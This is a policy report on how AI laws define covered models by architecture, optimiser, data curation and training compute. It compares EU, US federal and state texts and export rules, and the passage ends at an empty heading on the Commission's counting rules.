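# Defining covered training methods in AI regulation: architectures, optimisers and data curation

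## How a frontier model is made and what a legal definition must pick out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are large neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and other data. Several governments now regulate them, and each law must define what it covers. Most legal definitions use the number of computing operations in training. A few instead name methods: the design of the network (its architecture), the algorithm that adjusts the network during training (the optimiser), or the selection and preparation of the training data (data curation). Some combine the number of operations with a named method.

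People can't obey or enforce a rule unless they can tell what it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the effects of a vague definition: some companies do more than the rule requires out of caution, others do too little and are punished for an honest mistake, and the public pays for the extra litigation. Whether a definition is clear enough depends on what developers do when they make a model.

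### The steps of development

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers inside it called parameters, or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers, so it helps to ask whether each step in development does so. Two technical reports from November 2026 describe development in far more detail than the leading closed developers publish. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, covers six language models with public weights, data and code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers one large model from the company Reflection.

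Developers begin by gathering web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. They then curate this data, which means filtering out poor material, removing duplicates and deciding how much of each kind to use. Reflection ran separate pipelines for web pages, code and technical documents, and removed harmful content and personal information. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pre-training text are synthetic, meaning that a model generated them. Curation does not change the new model's parameters, but it largely determines the values that training gives them.

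A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model, which the team designed for phones, has a vocabulary of 64,256, and its tokeniser splits the same text into more tokens. Tokenising doesn't change the model's parameters, but it affects how much data a developer appears to have used, because developers count their data in tokens.

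Next the developer chooses the architecture, which includes the number of layers in the network, their width and how they connect. Both reports describe transformers, the standard design for language models. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts transformer divides many of its layers into sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Beam has 256 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for each token. The architecture determines the number of parameters, and training later gives them useful values.

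The developer also chooses an optimiser, the algorithm that decides how to change the parameters after each batch of data. The K2 Team used AdamW, and Reflection used a related optimiser, AdamC. Developers test such choices on small models first. Reflection tested each change on a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and adopted it if it reliably reached the same result with less computation and did no damage elsewhere. These experiments train the small models' parameters, but only the resulting decision carries over to the large model.

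The next stage is pre-training, in which the model reads a stretch of text and predicts each next token (the forward pass). A backward pass then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The K2 Team repeated this process 450,000 times for its largest model, using batches of about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge and, for this model, took most of the compute.

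Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which continues to change the parameters in the same way but on more carefully chosen data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage and increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), several frontier coding models have a mid-training stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, and their developers rarely explain how they built the data for it. If a legal text divides development into pre-training and fine-tuning, it is unclear where mid-training belongs.

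Post-training adapts the model for particular uses and also changes its parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, then merged their weights into one. The merge took a few minutes, so a developer can produce a new set of parameters with almost no computation. Reflection's reinforcement learning, by contrast, ran for four weeks on about 10,500 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the training), while its pre-training took less than four weeks on 6,144 of the same chips. Chip time is not the same as operations, since chips can sit partly idle and some of the time went on generating attempts,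 but it is no longer safe to assume that post-training is a small addition.

Evaluation measures what the model can do without changing its parameters, although the K2 Team used the results to choose data for later stages. On release, a developer either publishes the weights or offers access through a service. The parameters can change at this stage too. For example, the K2-Horizon release includes 23 quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token.

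### Estimating training compute

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pre-training there is a simple estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

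Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before buying any chip time, which is a large part of the appeal of a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N means the active parameters, because the experts that a token bypasses perform no computation on it. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 501.3 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, overstating the compute by a factor of more than twenty.

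The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, but in practice the omission has been minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. They recommend applying the formula to each training phase separately. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that gives roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 2.7 × 10²³ for mid-training.

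Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the guidelines' examples, an image model took 200,000 GPU hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which comes to about 10²³ FLOP at an assumed 50% utilisation. This method has an advantage when training includes a lot of reinforcement learning. If D counts only pre-training tokens, 6ND leaves out Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning, while the chips' running time includes all of it.

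### What a definition can attach to

The most familiar thing for a legal definition to pick out is the model itself, which is a set of parameters together with the architecture that uses them. A rule about models can apply for as long as the model exists, whoever holds it. However, it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers update their models often and build new ones out of old ones. Erben and colleagues consider the idea of a discrete model increasingly ambiguous.

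A training run is an event, so a regulator can impose requirements before it starts, but where it begins and ends is unclear. The public logs for the largest K2-Horizon model list eight runs, and its development included two phases of pre-training, four of mid-training and five specialists trained in parallel. Whether "a run" exceeds a given size depends on which of these are added together.

A rule can also apply to a technique, whatever model it is used in. For example, it might cover anyone who trains with reinforcement learning or uses a particular optimiser. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 includes a list of methods. Developers know which techniques they will use by the time they write the training code, but outsiders have a harder time finding out. Records of chip use show how much computation training used, whatever the method,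 but Erben and colleagues observe that these records do not show which operations each technique used.

Research covers more than any of these. It includes experiments with small models, like Reflection's ladder, and can include a mathematical result that involves no training. A rule can also be based on the developer rather than the technology, and apply to companies above a certain headcount, revenue or level of spending.

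The property a law uses to identify models affects when the law can start to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can estimate training compute in advance, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and learn its effect on society only after deployment. A law that identifies models by their number of users therefore applies too late to govern how developers chose the training data.

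Definitions also serve different purposes. One may trigger duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Another may determine when a developer has to tell a regulator or the public which methods or how much compute it used. A third may set out what the law prohibits. The same wording can suit one purpose and not another, because mistakes have different consequences. If a definition covers a harmless project, a disclosure rule adds paperwork but a prohibition stops the project. A prohibition also has to be clear before anyone acts, whereas a developer can report a method after using it.

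### How a definition can miss its target

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers things its authors had no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it omits things they had reason to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a law on risky AI models that applies only to companies above a certain size. It would be over-inclusive because it would cover a huge, long-established firm in another industry that is merely exploring AI, and under-inclusive because it would miss a small company whose models are powerful and influential, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

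Errors like these are hard to avoid because what worries legislators is usually hard to measure, so they use a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the measure itself eventually became obsolete and that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for the risk.

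A named technique is also a proxy, and often an imprecise one. The K2 Team trained all six of its models with AdamW, from the one for phones to the one with 379 billion parameters. A rule for models trained with AdamW would therefore cover the phone model, which few legislators would intend. Reflection trained Beam, which has more parameters than any of the six, with AdamC, so the rule would miss it unless it also covered related optimisers.

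## Techniques named in legal definitions of AI and of foundation models

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act used a method-based definition of AI, meaning one that covers a system because of the techniques used to make it. This draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (April 2021), defined an "AI system" as software that was developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" and that could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

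### The 2021 list and its removal

The annex, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, listed three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules written by human specialists. The third was "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

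The Commission wanted a definition that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and added the list to give companies legal certainty. Article 4 of the proposal allowed it to update the list, but only on the basis of characteristics similar to those of the techniques already listed. A new technique unlike those listed might not have qualified, although an update would matter most for such a technique.

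Most objections were that the definition was too broad. Much ordinary software produces predictions or recommendations, so the second condition excluded little, and the third group in the annex covered much of everyday computing. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales uses a statistical approach, and a program that plans delivery routes uses search or optimisation. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), published on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, warned that the definition could cover many straightforward systems. Member states also worried that it would cover traditional software, according to a Euractiv report quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

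The Minimize Regret blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), however, welcomed a list that "includes everything". There is a reasonable case for this, because the proposal attached its heavier duties to particular uses, such as assessing creditworthiness. An unfair loan refusal does the same harm whether the bank used a simple formula or a neural network.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, sided with the critics. Its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), deleted Annex I and limited the definition to systems that infer how to achieve their objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". It moved the detail into recitals, numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that help courts interpret the articles but are not themselves rules.

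The Council narrowed the definition less than it appeared to. It moved statistical methods from the annex to recital 6a, which gave logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning. (Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay.) The one real exclusion the Council added was for systems that run only on rules written by people.

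Recital 6a also defined learning, as "the computational process of optimizing from data the parameters of the model". Simple linear regression fits this exactly. To predict sales y from price x, it uses the line y = a + bx and chooses the two parameters a and b that minimise the total squared error over past observations:

Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

Training a neural network is the same kind of task as fitting a line to data, but with billions of parameters instead of two. The optimiser has to approach a good answer in many small steps, whereas a short formula gives the best line at once. Neither difference matters under the Council's definition of learning.

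The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, names no technique in its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most official definitions back to the OECD, whose wording also underlies Article 3(1).

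In the final Act, only recital 12 still names techniques. It mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and repeats the exclusion for systems based on rules written solely by people. The Commission's role in updating the definition also changed. The 2021 proposal would have let it amend a binding list of techniques, and the Council's text would have let it adopt binding acts specifying them. Under the final Act, it writes non-binding guidelines.

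### How guidelines brought the techniques back

In ordinary technical usage, inference means running a finished model, and almost any program derives outputs from inputs, so the word "infers" can't separate AI from other software without more explanation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the term with reference to how developers build a system. The Commission approved the draft in February 2025 and issued the formal text in July.

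The Commission reads "infers how to" as referring to the building phase as well as to use. It then turns to recital 12 for the techniques that make inference possible during building, which it calls "AI techniques". It says these include supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning, deep learning, and a list of logic-based methods that ends with "search and optimisation methods". This brings back much of Annex I, in a document that only the Court of Justice of the EU can confirm or overrule.

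The guidelines also exclude four kinds of simple system: systems that improve mathematical optimisation, basic data processing systems, systems based on classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer) and simple prediction systems. The reasons for these exclusions differ and are not always consistent with each other.

A route planner that uses no training data and searches through possible routes by a fixed procedure is probably outside the Act, but its developer could find support for either conclusion. Search and optimisation methods are on the Commission's list of AI techniques. However, the guidelines exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a standard search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves, because it applies predefined rules without learning from data. The route planner resembles this chess program.

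A bank's credit-scoring system based on logistic regression is harder to classify, and its classification matters more because credit scoring is a high-risk use. The bank's software learns its parameters from past loans, so it satisfies recital 12 on a plain reading. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and give linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. If the Act doesn't cover a system that approximates logistic regression, it would be odd for it to cover logistic regression itself. But the exclusion concerns systems for improving optimisation, and the bank is using regression to judge borrowers.

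The exclusion for simple prediction doesn't resolve the question either. It applies to any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and the examples are mostly averages, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. It is unclear whether logistic regression counts as basic. The test also depends on results rather than methods, so read literally, it would exempt a deep neural network that predicts no better than an average.

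In other cases, a system's purpose determines whether it is covered. The Commission's guidelines exclude machine learning models that speed up weather simulations by approximating the behaviour of clouds, even though such models may be neural networks. The stated reason is that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, but a few paragraphs later the Commission defines basic data processing as work done without machine learning. It also suggests that long use of a method is a sign that it is basic. But gradient descent, the idea behind the optimisers that train today's largest models, dates from the nineteenth century, so age is a poor guide to whether a method is basic.

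The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list is possible. That is fair, but it leaves the bank uncertain about regression. The old list in Annex I was too broad, but it was clear on that point.

### Method words in definitions of large models

Every version of the EU definition of an AI system covers both systems built on large language models and small model-based spam filters. Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models therefore need a second definition. Several such definitions also mention training methods. Deleting a phrase and checking whether the definition still covers the same models is one way to test whether the phrase has any legal effect.

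The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), mentions self-supervision but does not require it. The definition covers an AI model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "including where" its developer trained it on a large amount of data with "self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from unlabelled data, as a language model does when it predicts the next token in pre-training. The word "including" makes the technique an example, so removing it would not change which models are covered. The definition still applies to a general model that learned in some other way, and it excludes narrow models even if they learned by self-supervision.

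The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not rely on self-supervision either. Their main criterion, reproduced in Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' annotations of legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, is training compute above a set amount together with an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. This criterion is only indicative, since a model that meets it can still be too narrow, such as one that only transcribes speech. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues note that the Commission does not explain "competently", although a developer is more likely to dispute that word than the reference to self-supervision.

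US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, included training methods in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be "trained on broad data", generally use "self-supervision", have "at least tens of billions of parameters", apply to many contexts, and perform well, or be easily made to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks.

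The word "generally" weakened the self-supervision condition so much that it is hard to say what would fail it. It might mean that the model learned mostly by self-supervision, or only that models of this kind usually do. The parameter condition was firmer and would have excluded a small model however dangerous it was. It did not specify how to count parameters in mixture-of-experts models, but "contains" suggests counting all of them, not only the active ones. A model with 40 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active, would therefore probably have met the condition.

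In practice these words did little, because a different definition decided who had to report to the government. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order included a temporary definition for reporting, whose only test for general-purpose models was training compute. The one method phrase in that definition set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA. Without that phrase, many biology models would not have had to report. The order did not specify how to measure "primarily" when a developer mixes DNA with ordinary text.

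The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a "broad data set", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets the same three conditions. A model must meet all three, so the data condition has legal effect. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a compute threshold, so a model whose data set is not broad is not a frontier model, however much compute its developer used.

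The bill does not define "broad". It would let a Department of Commerce official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the provision on updating coverage gives no similar power over the data condition. If developers found a way to make general models from narrow data, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

None of these definitions names an architecture, so they apply equally to a dense transformer, a mixture of experts or a design not yet invented. Sun and colleagues propose defining an AI model as trained parameters and their accompanying architecture, but their definition covers any architecture.

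### Models trained by reinforcement learning or on narrow data

Self-supervision on broad data was a good description of how developers made large models in 2023, but it is less complete now that reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, as it did for Reflection's Beam. A model like Beam still meets the method criteria in all of these definitions because it began with pre-training on a broad collection of text. The FRONTIER bill does not require most of the training to use broad data, and it explicitly counts compute from later reinforcement learning towards the threshold.

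A model trained by reinforcement learning from the start would be a more serious test of these definitions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, by playing against itself without any human games. AlphaZero was far too narrow to be a foundation model, but if a developer trained a general model the same way, in thousands of simulated environments, the AI Act would cover it because of what it could do. Under the FRONTIER bill, lawyers would have to argue about whether experience a model generates itself is a "data set", and whether using many environments makes that data set broad.

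Synthetic data raises a similar question when it covers a narrow range of subjects. It can be broad, since models can generate text on every subject, and the K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens formed part of a varied collection. But suppose a model trained only on synthetic mathematics and program code turned out to reason well about chemistry and law. Article 3(63) would cover it once it performed a wide enough range of tasks competently. The FRONTIER bill might not, since the model's developer could say truthfully that the data set was limited to two subjects and that nobody designed the model for general use.

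No leading developer is known to make general models this way, so the gap is mostly hypothetical for now. Specialised biology models are a more immediate problem. The FRONTIER bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, but a large model trained only on DNA and protein sequences would probably not meet the "broad data set" condition. The revoked executive order covered such models by naming their data, so its method phrase widened the definition, whereas the one in the FRONTIER bill narrows it.

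### The definition of training in US export guidance

All these texts rely on the word "trained", but few define it. The FRONTIER bill describes a model weight as a number "adjusted through training" without defining training. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips, defines it in a one-sentence footnote to its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025). Under this definition, training "involves" giving a model "large quantities of data" and "using optimization algorithms" to judge its outputs and improve its performance.

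The statement is guidance on existing export rules, but the word can affect whether a company needs a licence. A company may need one to supply advanced chips if it knows that a cloud provider will use them to train a model for a party based in China or certain other countries, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The mention of optimisation algorithms excludes almost nothing, because developers use one whenever they train a neural network. AdamW and AdamC both qualify, and so would a successor, which makes the phrase more durable than a list of named optimisers. The phrase also slightly misdescribes what an optimiser does. An optimiser changes the parameters after a separate step has measured how good the outputs are.

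The more important omission is any mention of parameters. A developer can use an automated search to find the instructions that get the best answers from a finished model on a large set of questions. This feeds in data and improves performance with an optimisation algorithm, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples does change them, but may not involve "large quantities of data". The Bureau could still treat such fine-tuning as training, because "involves" is looser than "means".

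Reinforcement learning also divides the work between chips, with some generating the model's attempts at a task and others updating its parameters. If a cloud provider supplies only the first kind, it is debatable whether its chips "conduct training". The Bureau's separate warning to US persons partly covers this case, because it extends to support that "may assist" training.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was more precise, defining training data by reference to "fitting its learnable parameters, including the weights of a neural network". A definition of training based on that phrase would include the small fine-tuning job and exclude the search for better instructions. It would still be unclear whether the definition covered the K2 Team's merger of five specialist models, which produced new parameters without fitting them to any data.

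## Compute thresholds and the operations they count

A compute threshold lets legislators avoid naming techniques, but they must still choose a number and decide which operations count towards it. In the United States, nearly every law and bill on frontier models uses the same number. The counting rules are less settled, and they determine whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

### Thresholds in the United States and the European Union

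The US threshold is 10²⁶ operations. It first appeared in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The threshold has outlasted the order, though Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that it has no strong technical basis. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act began with a similar threshold, along with a minimum computing cost of $100 million and a separate test for distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 dropped the cost minimum and the distillation test and adopted California's wording. Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026.

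Two federal proposals, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER bill, also use the number. The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors, introduced the FRONTIER bill in July 2026.

The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and the European Commission uses 10²³ to identify general-purpose models. The table also includes one export control, US entry 4E091.

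| Text | Legal status | Threshold (operations) | Scope and further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report to the government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Law in force | More than 10²⁵ | General-purpose models; the developer can rebut the presumption |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Non-binding guidance | More than 10²³ | Indicative only; the model must also generate language, or images or video from text |
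| California SB 53 | Law in force | More than 10²⁶ | Foundation models; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Follows California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, effective January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Follows California, and adds compulsory audits |
| US export entry 4E091 | In the regulations but not enforced, as of May 2026 | 10²⁶ or more | Exports of unpublished model weights |
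| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | More than 10²⁶ | Developers with gross revenue above $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Foundation models; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | State bill | More than 10²⁶ | Follows California |

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which chiefly means those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception, but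 it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base its case on safety measures, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.

Training methods also matter when a developer contests the presumption, because the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data curation and training techniques, along with test results or forecasts. The developer might show, for example, that it used the compute on an inefficient design. Below 10²⁵, the Commission has to make the case, and it can designate a model if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

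The lower EU threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A smaller model can exceed it while a larger one falls short, as two of the Commission's examples show. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below it. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, so the second model would still count as general-purpose if it could competently perform a wide range of tasks.

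### Money as a second condition

Several texts combine compute with revenue or cost. SB 53 requires any developer of a frontier model to publish a basic transparency report and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes SB 53 too narrowly, as covering only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

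The Great American AI Act would exempt more developers, because it excludes any with gross revenue of $50 million or less. A company that had raised billions from investors but had no product yet could train a model of any size without becoming a "frontier developer". The U.S. House bill introduced in July removed that revenue minimum from the basic definition. It would define a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. The same company would therefore have some duties, but not the heavier ones that apply to large developers.

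Cost conditions have been less successful. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It valued the computation at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Since a model had to meet both conditions, falling chip prices would have exempted models even if developers used just as much compute. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, has no operation threshold. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million across its models in the previous year. CSIS suggests that this would catch inexpensive but capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

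In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the US threshold of 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, and the leading developers publish little about their training, so there may well be more. Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models approach the threshold, the counting rules will matter to more developers.

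### What the US state laws count

SB 53's one sentence on counting compute provides that the total "shall include" computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, which predates the signed Act, has the same sentence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Act closely follows the definitions in California and New York.

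SB 53 adds the compute used for later reinforcement learning to that used for pre-training, which closes an obvious way around the threshold. Otherwise, a developer could stop pre-training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, call the result a finished model, and treat another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning as a separate project. Under SB 53 the two add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the model is a frontier model. Mid-training should count as well, either as part of the original run or as a material modification, so it matters little here whether it is classed as pre-training or fine-tuning.

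The sentence does not mention synthetic data, data curation or abandoned runs. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers them, because "include" normally introduces a partial list. A regulator might say that a model is "trained using" all the computing power that contributed to it. The developer would answer that generating or filtering text is not training, since neither changes the new model's parameters. The developer has the better argument on abandoned runs, because "the original training run" is singular and suggests the run that produced the model.

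This reading treats similar work differently. Computing "for" reinforcement learning naturally covers generating the model's attempts at a task as well as learning from them. If a developer instead has a model generate the same attempts in advance, saves the successful ones as a data set, and fine-tunes on them, the chips do much the same work. But the developer can call most of that work data preparation and leave it out of the compute count.

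Under SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer on starting to train a frontier model for which they have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ is therefore covered from the start of training. The planned total includes only operations that count toward the threshold, so a developer unsure whether to include synthetic data generation is also unsure when its duties begin.

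The US laws count "integer or floating-point operations", which covers arithmetic on whole numbers as well as on floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations. The difference has no practical effect yet, because developers train today's large models almost entirely in floating point. If someone found a good way to train with whole-number arithmetic, a model trained that way could have a very low count under the EU's wording and the full count under California's.

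### A defined term in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill copies the sentence on counting compute in California's SB 53, but changes "other material modifications" to "other substantial modification". SB 53 doesn't define its phrase, so the ordinary meaning applies, and that easily covers further training. The change causes a problem because the bill defines "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of model weights and the addition of a new feature.

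These changes involve little or no training compute. Releasing weights, for example, means copying files. Yet the counting sentence uses the term for work that adds to a training total. Read literally, the bill counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the trivial computation involved in deployment changes. It might not count a long period of further pre-training on an existing model, if the developer could show that this was not fine-tuning. The definition is also circular, because it applies to changes to a "frontier model" when the count is meant to determine whether the model is one.

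The most likely explanation is a drafting accident. The bill uses "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety plan and "substantial modification" for changes to a model that require new disclosures. The second definition works well for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but not for adding up operations. A court would probably try to make the sentence workable by reading "other" to imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are modifications of the same general kind. The Commerce official in charge would also have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but these would have to fit the bill's definition. Congress could solve the problem by replacing the phrase with "other training".

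### The export rule and its exclusion for curation

Entry 4E091 has a fuller counting rule than any of the state laws. It appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. It counts operations from pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but excludes "the collection and curation of the input training data". Few other legal texts mention data curation in a compute rule.

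Synthetic data has a separate test. If more than 10% of the training operations use unpublished data from a single model, the developer must add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must also add the operations that trained it. Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model count as a single generator. When several unpublished generators each exceed the 10% threshold, the developer adds the training operations of only the largest. No operation is counted twice.

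The test can sharply raise a model's total. For example, a company might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of them on text from its own unpublished older model. If the older model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the new model's total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶. If only 9% of the new model's training operations had been on that text, the total would have stayed at 6 × 10²⁵. A minimum makes sense because almost every large data set now contains some text from other models, but the sudden jump gives developers an incentive to stay just below 10%. They could also generate the text with several unrelated models so that each one's share stays below 10%.

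The distinction between synthetic data and curation is also hard to apply. A developer who has a model rewrite web pages into clearer prose is both curating old text and generating new text. The rewritten page is data "generated by" a model, so the synthetic-data test probably applies despite the exclusion. If the model only scores pages and discards the bad ones, the work is curation because the model generates no training text.

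The entry has had almost no practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Department of Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" because the department had not finished rescinding it. As of 12 May 2026, 4E091 was still law, but officials had instructions not to enforce it.

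### The Commission's counting rules

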